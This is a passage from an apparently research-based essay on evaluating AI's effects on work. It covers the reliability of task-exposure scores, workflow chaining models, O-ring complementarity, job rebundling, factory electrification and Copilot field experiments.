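They gave no timetable. They also warned that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks is a poor description of how people do most jobs. Lund and colleagues find that others often omit this caveat when they reuse the scores. A list of tasks might be a poor description because, for one, a single slow step can hold up everything else.

The ratings separated likely uses of AI from unlikely ones quite well, at least for one company's users. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compared the ratings with what people asked its chatbot Claude to do. Tasks rated as fully exposed accounted for 68% of use, and tasks rated as not exposed for only 3%, even though the latter make up about 44% of the list according to Steele and Cruz's *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026).

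They are much less reliable as a measure of how much work is exposed. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the same tasks and rating instructions to newer models. Depending on the model, between 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks were rated as exposed, and between 3% and 51% of occupations were rated at high risk, according to Northwestern University's summary of the study, *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%.

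Newer systems can do more, so some of the rise since GPT-4 may be real. Progress can't explain the gap between the ratings from GPT-5 and those from the version of Claude in the study, because the two models came out within months of each other. The choice of rater also affects later research. When Yin and colleagues estimated the effect of exposure on employment in US counties, they found a significant fall using one model's ratings and a small, insignificant rise using another's.

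Even with stable ratings, a fall in employment in exposed occupations would not show that AI caused the fall. Steele and Cruz describe a payroll study that found declines of up to 13% among younger workers in the most exposed occupations, and research that attributes weak entry-level hiring to remote work. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), which uses the Eloundou ratings, raises another difficulty, which is that some of the deterioration came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

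### How well exposure predicts use

Researchers have built exposure scores in several other ways. Webb compared the wording of AI patents with the wording of tasks. Felten and colleagues matched the abilities a job requires to those AI had demonstrated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had people rate how suitable tasks were for machine learning. The results can differ widely. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's scores and Felten's.

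High correlations can mislead too. An index in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) has a correlation of about 0.91 with the Eloundou scores across all tasks, but only 0.38 to 0.43 after excluding tasks that AI cannot physically do. Much of the agreement comes from both indexes giving low scores to physical tasks such as bricklaying. They agree far less when an evaluator compares one office job with another.

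Bick and colleagues tested six scores against their survey of US workers from August 2025 to May 2026. For each occupation, they measured the share of workers who used generative AI for their job, then calculated how much of the variation between occupations each score explained.

| Exposure score | Variation in use explained |
|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018) | 0.6% |
| Webb (2020) | 23% |
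| Felten and colleagues (2021) | 53% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, no credit for extra software | 4.5% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, half credit | 40% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, full credit | 50% |

The best predictor dates from before ChatGPT, so newer scores aren't always better. Among the Eloundou scores, the cautious version, which counted only what a language model could do without extra software, was nearly useless as a predictor. This may be because companies have since built much of that software, and workers now get it as part of the product.

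Some occupations are far from the prediction. The full-credit score implies that 54% of receptionists and information clerks would use AI, but 7.6% do. It implies about 20% for construction equipment operators, but 61% use it. Some occupations in the survey had as few as 20 respondents, so such figures are rough. Bick and colleagues suggest that rules about confidential data and weak incentives limit clerical workers' use of AI, while people with more freedom in how they work adopt it more readily.

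In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue that exposure scores reflect only how good AI is at a task, while an employer also cares how good the worker is, what she is paid and what the AI costs to use. Suppose it costs $1.20 to have AI answer a customer's call, including the cost of fixing its mistakes. A clerk who earns $20 an hour and answers 20 calls an hour costs $1 a call, so AI isn't worth using. If she answers only ten, she costs $2 a call and AI is worth using, even though the task's exposure score is the same.

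Lindenlaub and colleagues built an index on this principle of comparative advantage and tested it on a representative survey of German employees. It accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI use across occupations, against 14% for exposure alone, and the two measures differ substantially for about 30% of workers. The comparison somewhat favors the new index, because they inferred the cost of using AI from observed adoption. An evaluator could not calculate the index in the same way for a system that nobody has adopted yet. Some exposure scores also do much better in the US, so the 14% does not apply to exposure scores in general.

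Defenders of exposure scores can fairly reply that the scores were never meant to predict present use. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, say the scores are best read as "indicating potential for change". In their model, a lawyer who is unusually good at processing documents loses when AI takes over that work, while a colleague who is better with clients gains because she can spend more time with them. Both lawyers have the same exposure score, which correctly indicates that their job will change.

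Low use today may also reflect temporary barriers. Bick and colleagues found that people who had already been using generative AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs, perhaps because they had learned where it helps. If so, the receptionists' 7.6% could rise as they gain experience.

But if low use never counts against a score, as this defence implies, it is hard to say what evidence would. An evaluator can test the potential directly by giving some receptionists the AI system and timing them on the tasks that the score marks as exposed. If the time doesn't halve, the rating is wrong, whatever the reasons for low use elsewhere. Exposure scores are an easy way to choose which occupations to test, and for that they only have to rank work roughly in the right order.

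### Work that an old list leaves out

Rating every entry on a list correctly still leaves out work that isn't on the list. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive US census lists of job titles and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. A new title can be an old job renamed, so it helps to look at the tasks as well.

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, compared job descriptions from the government's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in O\*NET in 2018. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each task as a list of numbers, then looked for the closest task in the other catalogue. They counted a 1977 task with no close match as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match as added. Proofreaders, for instance, no longer place "proof and copy side by side on reading board". By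 this method, 65% of the removed tasks were routine and 76% of the added ones were abstract.

The routine share of all tasks fell from 50% in the 1977 list to 32% in the 2018 list. Computers are good at routine work, so an evaluator who used the 1977 list in 2018 would have overstated how much of people's work was suited to computers. The size of the error is uncertain because the two lists differ in how their compilers wrote them as well as in the work they describe.

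AI is already adding tasks to some jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations in Denmark and found that AI chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4% of the workers. Some now check AI output. Others don't use a chatbot themselves but still have new work, such as teachers who have to judge whether a pupil used one for homework.

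The 8.4% is a share of people, so the share of working hours is probably much smaller. It also doesn't represent the whole Danish workforce, because Humlum and Vestergaard used the Eloundou scores to decide which occupations to study. But even a few hours matter if workers spend them checking, because an evaluator whose task list predates AI would leave those hours out and overstate the uplift.

Old categories can also hide new work. Researchers who study chatbot records often use a language model to assign each conversation to an O\*NET activity. Bick and colleagues note that one such study put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. Most people edit as part of another task, such as preparing a report or a legal document, and the model has no information about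 the user's occupation. If someone's new job were to correct AI-written product descriptions, their conversations would probably be put in the same category, and the evaluator would not learn that the job exists.

### Dating the list and sampling the work

An evaluator should note on a task list when the tasks were recorded, when the time spent on them was measured, and which AI system the raters had in mind. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) recommends treating old exposure scores as "dated measurements" and repeating them periodically. An evaluator who repeats them should have the new rater score the old list as well. Otherwise, she can't tell a change in the work from a change in the rater, and Yin and colleagues showed that changing the rater can more than triple the result.

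The list should come from people's actual work as well as from job descriptions. One method is to contact workers at random moments over a few ordinary weeks and ask what they are doing and whether they are using AI. The sample should include people who don't use AI, whom chatbot records miss. A few weeks of sampling will miss rare, long tasks such as the annual budget, so the evaluator also needs calendars or project records. The O\*NET entries can help remind workers of tasks they forget to mention, as long as workers can strike out any they don't do.

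Workers also need to be able to answer "none of these". The share of hours that fits no entry, u, shows how far an exposure score could be wrong because of missing tasks. If E is the exposure of the hours that do fit, and their ratings and weights are right, then:

(1 − u) × E ≤ exposure of all hours ≤ (1 − u) × E + u

The lower limit is the exposure if none of the unlisted work is exposed, and the upper limit is the exposure if all of it is. If the policy analyst's listed work has an exposure of 0.65 but a tenth of her hours match no task on the list, her true exposure is between 0.585 and 0.685, which is close enough for most purposes. If 30% of her hours match no task, the range is 0.455 to 0.755, and the evaluator should add tasks to the list before quoting a score.

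A modest survey is enough to measure u. With 400 random moments, an estimate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more if many of the moments come from the same few people. The survey should also ask workers who choose "none of these" to describe what they were doing, because their descriptions can become new entries on the list.

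## Choosing the unit: a step, a task or the whole workflow

Even with a complete, recent list of tasks, an evaluator has to decide how much work each test should cover. She can test an AI system on single steps or on the whole workflow, meaning the ordered steps, handoffs and checks that produce a result. Single steps are easier to test, and exposure scores rate work in pieces of roughly that size. But adding up the step results gives the right total only if the way people do one step doesn't affect the others.

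### One check for several steps

Suppose the policy analyst writes a short briefing every week. She takes 10 minutes to collect the latest figures, 3 minutes to choose the ones that matter and 10 minutes to write the text. An AI system gets each of these steps right 90% of the time. For each attempt at a step, she needs 4 minutes to instruct the system and check the result, and she tries again whenever the result is wrong. Each step needs 1/0.9 attempts on average, so it takes her 4/0.9 ≈ 4.4 minutes.

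An evaluator who tests each step separately will give collecting and writing to the AI and leave choosing to the analyst, who is faster at it. The briefing then takes 4.4 + 3 + 4.4 ≈ 11.9 minutes instead of 23.

But the analyst could have the AI do all three steps and check only the finished briefing. Say the check takes her 6 minutes, because there is more to look at. The AI gets all three steps right 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, so the briefing takes 6/0.73 ≈ 8.2 minutes. She is better than the AI at choosing figures, but to do that step herself she would have to interrupt the AI, check what it had collected and restart it. Her uplift on this briefing is 1.9 based on the step tests, but she could get 2.8 by giving the AI the whole briefing.

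Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, call such a run of steps an AI chain. Its expected cost in human time is:

time for a chain = time for one check / product of the steps' success rates

In their basic model, checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step, which would bring the briefing down to 5.5 minutes. They add that the argument still holds if the check takes longer, provided the extra checking takes less time than the added step would take on its own. For the briefing, the chain is better than the step-by-step split as long as its check takes less than about 8.7 minutes.

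Their own example is more extreme. The first of three steps takes a person 25 minutes to do or to check, and the AI succeeds at it 95% of the time. The second takes a person 6 minutes to do, and the AI succeeds only 30% of the time. The third takes a person 8 minutes to do or 4 to check, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time. Choosing the faster option for each step separately takes an average of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, the average is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 15.6 minutes. About three in four attempts fail, but each failure adds only another 4-minute check. The model treats the AI's running costs as zero, which is generous when so many attempts fail. An evaluator who saw the 30% success rate would probably have ruled out AI for the second step.

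The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves. Demirer and colleagues describe a workflow with two steps that are fairly easy for AI and two that are hard for it. Each easy step takes a person 8 minutes. Checking the AI's output takes 6 minutes and the AI succeeds 70% of the time, so an easy step done with AI would take 6/0.7 ≈ 8.6 minutes on average. Each hard step takes a person 6 minutes and is even less suitable for AI. If easy and hard steps alternate, the person does everything, in 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, the AI can do both with one check in 6/0.7² ≈ 12.2 minutes, and the total falls to 24.2. A list that doesn't record the order of the steps, such as O\*NET, would be the same for both workflows.

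Chaining also means that a small improvement in AI can have a sudden effect. In another of their examples, a workflow has a hard step that takes a person 6 minutes and an easy step that takes her 8 minutes to do, or 4 to check if the AI does it. An AI of quality α succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α¹¹. When α rises from 0.85 to 0.90, the person should still do the hard step herself, and the total time falls only from 10.7 minutes to 10.4. When α rises from 0.90 to 0.95, chaining the two steps becomes worthwhile, and the total falls to 7.4 minutes. An evaluator extrapolating from the first improvement would expect the second to save about a quarter of a minute, but it saves three minutes.

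### What a chain test has to measure

In this model, the option of chaining can only reduce the time work takes, because people can always go back to checking every step. Tests of single steps therefore understate the possible gain. This assumes, however, that a check catches every mistake.

Suppose instead that the analyst misses one wrong result in five, whether she is checking a step or a whole briefing. About 4.3% of her briefings go out with an error if she checks the collecting and the writing separately, and 6.9% if she uses the chain. The chain saves her 4 minutes a briefing but adds 2.6 errors per hundred briefings. Dividing the minutes saved by the extra errors, as Lijo does, shows that the chain is worth using only if an error takes less than about two and a half hours to fix. She may well miss more than one in five when she hasn't seen the figures behind the text.

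Multiplying success rates can also mislead, because it assumes that failures are independent. An evaluator who tests the writing step alone will usually supply correct figures, but when the steps are chained, the AI writes from whatever it has collected. An early mistake may spoil the later steps, or the AI may notice it and fix it. Retrying also helps less than the formula implies if the AI makes the same mistake every time.

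The remedy is to run some stretches of the workflow whole. There are fewer to consider than one might expect. A ten-step workflow allows almost 11,000 ways of dividing the work between a person and AI chains, but it contains only 55 stretches of adjacent steps. With a time for each stretch, the evaluator can find the best arrangement by a method that Demirer and colleagues describe. She works forward from the first step, and the best time up to step k is the smaller of:

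- the best time up to step k − 1, plus the time to do step k by hand
- the best time up to some earlier step, plus the time for a chain from there to step k

For the briefing, if a two-step chain takes 5 minutes to check, the best times are 4.4 minutes after one step, 6.2 after two and 8.2 after three. If even 55 stretches are too many to run, she can estimate most of them from the step results and run only the few that determine the answer.

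### Do people chain steps in practice?

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in existing data. They combined O\*NET tasks with the Eloundou ratings of what AI could speed up and with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. Since O\*NET doesn't give the order of tasks, they had a language model arrange each occupation's tasks in the most plausible sequence. They also used a catalogue in which practitioners had listed, in order, the steps of business processes such as procurement and order management.

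If people chain steps, the tasks they use AI for should come in unbroken runs. In the occupations, the average run was 1.45 tasks, which is longer than expected if the same tasks were arranged at random, but more than half the runs were single tasks. In the business processes, the average run was 1.16 steps, also longer than expected by chance.

In a comparison of similar tasks in different occupations, people were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the task immediately before or after. Using AI for tasks two places away made no clear difference.

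The third test was whether people use AI less when the steps it could do are scattered through the workflow. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in the business processes but not in the occupations, where the estimates were close to zero and too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. They think this is because the order of the occupational tasks was a language model's guess. That is plausible, but the business-process data also have a weakness. To find out where people used AI, the researchers had to match each step to the most similar O\*NET task, and only 4% of the steps had any recorded AI use.

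These associations don't show that chaining caused the pattern. Neighbouring tasks may use the same documents or software, which could make AI convenient for both. The data also don't show whether a person checked the AI's work between tasks, which is what distinguishes a chain from a series of separate requests. The evidence fits the model but doesn't include an estimate of how much time chaining saves, so an evaluator has to measure that in the workflow she is studying.

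### When saved time improves the other tasks

The chaining model measures only time, but people may also use the time AI saves to do their other tasks better. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies this effect in work whose overall quality is the product of the quality of each task, so one badly done task spoils the whole. The name comes from a 1993 theory of production that the economist Michael Kremer named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

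In the model in Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker divides *h* hours among *n* tasks. The quality of each task is *a* times the hours she spends on it, and her output is the product of the qualities. Her employer can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, *θ*, for a cost of *r*.

A conference organiser might have one day for four tasks (the programme, the venue, the budget and the publicity). If the quality of each task equals the share of the day she spends on it (a = h = 1), she does best by spending a quarter of the day on each. Each task then has a quality of 0.25, and her output is 0.25⁴ = 1/256.

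Now a machine takes over the publicity. She has a third of a day for each of the other three tasks, and output becomes θ × (1/3)³ = θ/27. That is more than 1/256 whenever θ is above 27/256, or about 0.11. So a machine can be less than half as good as she was at publicity and still make the conference better. An evaluator who compared the two on publicity alone would advise against the machine.

In general, automating one of n tasks raises output if:

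θ > (a·h/n) × ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ⁻¹

The first term is the quality the worker achieved before. The machine has to be half as good as she was if there are two tasks, 42% as good if there are four, and about 37% as good if there are very many.

These low thresholds depend on quality rising in proportion to time, which is a strong assumption. If doubling the time spent on a task improved it by only 15%, the machine would have to be about 84% as good as the organiser. There is also no improvement if her employer uses the saved time to give her a second conference or cut her hours. An evaluator can test the assumption without AI by giving some people extra time for the remaining tasks and having someone judge the results.

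The return from automating one task also depends on how many others the employer has automated. If the organiser's original output is 1 and each machine has a quality of 0.5, output rises to 4.7 with one task automated, 16 with two and 32 with three. If each machine costs 5, a trial of one shows a loss, although three would produce 32 for a cost of 15. A fourth machine would cut output back to 16, because a person who can spend the whole day on one task does it twice as well as the machine. Real jobs don't improve 32-fold, but the example shows how testing machines one at a time can lead an employer to reject machines that would pay for themselves together.

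*Workflows and Automation* gives another reason why automating the first few tasks in a group adds little to output. Doing one task can make a person better at related ones. For instance, a programmer who writes some of the code herself may find it easier to review the rest. People who benefit in this way keep doing some of the work that AI could do. Automating the remaining tasks adds more, because people then have less reason to keep practising. A timed test of one step would miss both effects, since it measures how fast the AI does the step and not whether people still do it by hand.

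### Why a high exposure score need not mean lost jobs

When the quality of a workflow is the product of the quality of its tasks, averaging the task scores can make AI look much more capable of doing the workflow on its own than it is. If a system scores 0.95 on three tasks and 0.2 on the fourth, its average is 0.76 but the product is 0.17. The fourth task is a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole result however well the others go.

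Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores will overstate displacement when tasks are complements, meaning that doing one well makes the others more valuable. In the organiser's case, machines do three of the four tasks, so a score that counted tasks would rate her job as 75% automated. Yet if a fourth machine replaced her, output would fall by half.

This protection doesn't last. With three machines, her presence adds θ³ − θ⁴ to output. This grows as the machines improve, peaks when θ is 0.75 and falls to zero when θ is 1. Gans accepts in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that wages become harder to predict once full automation is a credible prospect. A forecaster who saw the organiser's value rising could easily assume it would keep rising past 0.75.

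An employer may need fewer workers even as they become more valuable. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten but customers buy no more calculators, nine workers lose their jobs. But if lower prices bring in enough new customers, the firm hires more workers.

Exposure scores can understate the danger to jobs with only a few tasks. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. An employer has a much stronger reason to spend that money if the task is the last one a worker still does than if she has 19 others, because in the first case the employer also saves her wage. Imas therefore worries more about long-distance lorry drivers, who mostly just drive, than about management consultants, whose exposure scores are higher.

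Exposure scores overstate displacement when a job has several complementary tasks, at least one of those tasks still needs a person, and people will buy more of the product. An evaluator should check that these conditions hold for the occupation before discounting a high score.

### When employers redraw the jobs

The organiser in the last example kept her old job minus the automated parts. Employers may instead divide the remaining work among different people. Gans describes a radiologist who reads scans and advises other doctors, while a technical colleague handles quality assurance and oversees the hospital's models. If AI starts reading the scans, the hospital could have the radiologist oversee the AI as well as advise doctors. Or it could split the work between a senior clinician who advises doctors and a specialist who oversees the AI. The AI's score on reading a scan is the same either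 way, but the jobs require different skills and may pay differently.

Some researchers estimate AI's effect on wages by regression, which measures how pay changes with exposure to AI across many workers. Gans (2026) argues in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that these estimates can get even the direction of the effect wrong if they assume that jobs haven't changed. This result comes from the original version of the paper, published in May 2026.

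Suppose AI lowers pay by 4% in exposed jobs that keep their boundaries. Employers split 60% of exposed jobs into specialist roles, which adds 10 percentage points to the change in pay, and leave unexposed jobs as they were. A regression that ignores the splitting would estimate the effect of exposure on pay as −4 + 0.6 × 10 = +2%. The error can also go the other way. If AI raised pay by 4% in unchanged jobs, but 60% of employers merged specialist roles into broad ones, which took 10 percentage points off, the regression would estimate a fall of 2%.

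The +2% fairly describes the average change in pay in exposed jobs. It is wrong for workers whose jobs stayed the same and would be a poor forecast for a hospital planning to merge roles. Researchers can't correct for this by assuming the bias runs in a particular direction. Gans proposes measuring how jobs have changed in each place. In practice, this means recording which tasks each person does before and after, and following people who move to a new job title instead of dropping them from the sample.

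The same uncertainty appears in the part of Demirer and colleagues' model about job boundaries. An employer pays for all the skills a job requires during all of its hours, so a job costs its total skill multiplied by its total time. Splitting a job avoids paying for skills that are not being used, but handing work from one worker to the next takes time. In their example, three tasks require skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Handing over the work takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. The first column of figures below gives the cost of each arrangement in that example, and the other two give the costs when the example is changed to represent different uses of AI.

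| Arrangement | Before AI | AI cuts the skill for task 1 from 3 to 1 | AI cuts skill and time for task 3 from 2 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | 18.5 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 together | 18.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Tasks 2 and 3 together | 24.0 | 16.0 | 14.6 |
| One job | 30.0 | 20.0 | 13.4 |

Before AI, the employer does best by combining the first two tasks into one job. If AI makes the first task less demanding, the employer splits that job, but if AI nearly eliminates the third task, the employer merges all three. An evaluator who knew only that AI had improved one step could not predict which would happen.

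Gans later rewrote the paper around a different model of job boundaries, and the new abstract leaves out the result about wage regressions. It does include the finding that AI can lead employers to regroup tasks without automating any of them, just by helping one worker pick up where another left off. Tests of individual steps would not detect this change. The abstract also says that gradual technical change can move a lot of work between jobs even though employers save very little by redrawing the boundaries. A small measured saving is therefore weak evidence that last year's job descriptions still apply.

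### When step tests are enough

Evaluators have good practical reasons to test steps anyway. Testing a step takes minutes, many people can repeat the test, and a failure shows where the trouble is. A trial of a whole workflow may take a team weeks and produce only a handful of results. Gans considers task-level analysis the right place to start. He objects to treating a job as a checklist and crossing off the tasks exposed to AI.

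Testing an AI system on single steps is enough for some decisions. If the system saves enough to cover its price when people check every step, a buyer doesn't need to know how much more she could save by letting it do several steps in a row between checks. If it doesn't save enough, it might still be worth buying for a longer stretch of the work, so she should try it on the most promising stretch before turning it down.

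Step tests are also adequate where chaining can't happen. If a laboratory's rules require a named person to approve each stage, the checks will stay in place whatever the AI can do. The evaluator can then add up the stage times, as long as people don't use the saved time to improve other parts of the work and the laboratory isn't about to reorganise its jobs.

The test must include difficult cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. If an AI system can process 80% of a council's permit applications, but the other 20% used to take up half of the staff's time, the council will save at most half of that time. It will save less if the AI passes on the difficult applications half-finished and somebody has to work out what it has done.

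If the evaluator is unsure whether the steps affect each other, she can compare the step results with a sample of complete runs. For the analyst's briefing, the step results imply that 73% of complete runs should succeed if the steps don't affect each other. With 100 runs, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so a success rate of 50% would show that the steps interfere, while 70% would fit the prediction. She should also time the final checks in these runs, because the step tests don't measure how long it takes to check a whole briefing.

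## Measuring before and after work is reorganised

A trial of complete runs shows how well a workflow performs as currently arranged. If people later rearrange it around the AI system, the results can change a great deal even though the system hasn't. Rearranging work usually takes longer than buying software, so an evaluation soon after adoption mostly measures AI inside the old workflow.

### Electric motors on the old shafts

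In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American manufacturers replaced this system in three stages. From the 1880s, they swapped the steam engine for a large electric motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s, some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. After 1900, manufacturers increasingly gave every machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts.

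The shafts had determined where the machines stood. Without the shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work and spend less on moving materials. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

An evaluator in the 1890s who thought of electricity as a new way to turn a shaft would have compared fuel bills. Devine puts the typical coal saving from driving machines in groups at 20 to 25%, and fuel at 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving was at most 0.75% of those costs. By 1901, manufacturers were reporting 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. They reported this at engineering meetings, where those with disappointing results may have kept quiet, but even a tenth of that gain would have been worth more than the coal saved.

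The national figures show how long the gains took to appear. The table combines Devine's productivity series with the electric motor capacity that Atack and Bateman record in *Power in manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

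In 1919, more than half of the power was electric, yet productivity had grown no faster than in the decades before. Someone evaluating electricity that year could easily have called it a disappointment.

The economic historian Paul David and others estimated that electricity accounted for between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, after allowing for capital as well as labour (cited in Damron, 2025, *Gains from Factory Electrification*).

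Damron also followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by 10% relative to mills that did not. Extra machinery and power explained little of the gain, so he attributes most of it to better arrangement of the work, although he had no record of the mills' layouts. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were much more productive than those that kept some steam or water power, but this comparison is only suggestive because well-run mills may have been more likely to convert completely.

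### Bank tellers and radiologists

The apparent effect on jobs can also depend on when it is measured. The economist James Bessen reported in 2015 that the average urban bank branch in the US needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004, after cash machines took over much of the work of handing out cash. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. On these figures, the average branch lost 35% of its tellers, but urban branches as a whole lost only about 7% (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). The remaining tellers spent more time selling and advising.

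An evaluator in 2004 could reasonably have concluded that cash machines had done little harm to tellers' employment. Customers then moved to online and mobile banking, banks closed branches, and the number of US tellers fell from around 600,000 to under 400,000. The fall had other causes, so it doesn't disprove the 2004 conclusion. But anyone who had used that conclusion to advise a school leaver about a career in banking would have given bad advice.

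In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and doctors have been ordering more scans. A hospital that had stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have been short of staff, though this doesn't show what will happen to radiologists as AI improves.

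### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising work can lower productivity before raising it. Imagine an insurance office where ten people settle 100 claims a week. The office buys an AI system, and two of the ten spend half a year redesigning the work around it. The other eight settle 80 claims a week, so output per person across all ten falls by 20%. When the redesign is finished, the two return to claims and the office settles 130 a week, 30% more than at the start.

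On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named this the productivity J-curve in 2021, in work on a flaw in productivity statistics. Statisticians would count an extension to the office building as an investment, but they generally don't count a redesigned workflow, although the office also pays for it now and benefits later. Measured productivity is therefore too low during the redesign, because the statistics include the two people's hours but not the workflow they produce. Afterwards it is too high, because the office is benefiting from an asset that nobody has counted as an input.

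The lost claims matter to the office manager however statisticians treat them. During the redesign, the office settles 20 fewer claims a week for 26 weeks, a loss of 520 claims. It then settles 30 more a week than before the redesign, and takes another 17 weeks to make up the loss. A study that ended before week 43 would find that the office had settled fewer claims in total than if it had never bought the system.

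McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in US manufacturing, using data from 2017 and 2021 they collected with the Census Bureau. Factories that adopted industrial AI became less productive at first. They accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and shed workers, which suggests that the adjustment was costly and the dip was not just a statistical illusion. Early adopters that got through the dip later grew faster on average. An evaluator who looks only at these survivors leaves out the firms whose productivity never recovered.

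The dip may be shorter for today's AI than it was for electricity. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) notes that many firms already have the data, computing power and cloud services they need, and that to many users generative AI is just another app. But people still have to agree on who does what, and field studies suggest that this takes the longest.

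### Giving AI to one person at a time

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. The researchers, most of whom work for Microsoft, used software logs to follow what the workers did for six months.

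Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Workers who received Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours. Many of them rarely used it, so Dillon and colleagues also estimated the saving for people who used it in at least half of the weeks, and got 3.6 hours, or 31%. This estimate attributes the whole saving to regular users, so it is too high if occasional users saved time as well.

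Time in meetings didn't change, although people used Copilot most in meetings. This may be because better notes and summaries make meetings more useful, so people shift other work into them and use up the time they save. Or people may want fewer meetings but be unable to change them alone, since shortening a weekly meeting, unlike reorganising an inbox, takes the agreement of everyone who attends.

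Dillon and colleagues favour the second explanation. Workers with Copilot spent as long as before in recurring meetings and completed no more documents, which suggests that their responsibilities hadn't shifted. They were slightly more likely to arrive late at a meeting or leave early, which they could do without anyone's agreement. But a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), found that meeting time fell significantly at some firms and rose significantly at just as many others, so an average of zero may hide real changes in both directions.

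The experiment could not show what happens when everyone on a team has the assistant. The typical participant had one close colleague with access. Workers with more such colleagues showed no clear difference, but even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had it on average. Giving licences to scattered individuals allows a clean comparison but leaves the workflow much as it was, so an evaluator who uses this design measures what people can change by themselves.

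Programmers often have more control over how they divide their time. In *Generative AI and The Nature of Work*, Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) used the introduction of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, as a natural experiment. Their data cover more than 187,000 open-source developers from July 2022 to July 2024, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2025). Developers with access spent more of their effort on coding and less on managing projects, and they worked alone more and tried more new things. Two of the researchers say in GitHub's *Inside the research* that the shift was strongest in the first year, so the weights on a task list from July 2022 would soon have been wrong for these developers.

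A project may need more coordination even when one developer does less project management. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* found that Copilot use increased the code contributed to a project by 5.9%, but was also associated with an 8% increase in coordination. The two studies measure different things, so their figures can't be compared directly. Together they are a good reason to record the work of everyone on a project, because if some developers write more code and others have to discuss and merge it, a study of only the people with the assistant will overstate the gain.

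### One person or two?

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In one-day online workshops, 791 professionals developed product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, and with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, as early-stage teams at the company usually do. Experts marked the proposals without knowing how people had worked.

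The table gives average quality relative to people working alone without AI, in standard deviations. (One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average proposal and one better than 84% of the others.)

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | +0.37 |
| Pair | +0.24 | +0.39 |

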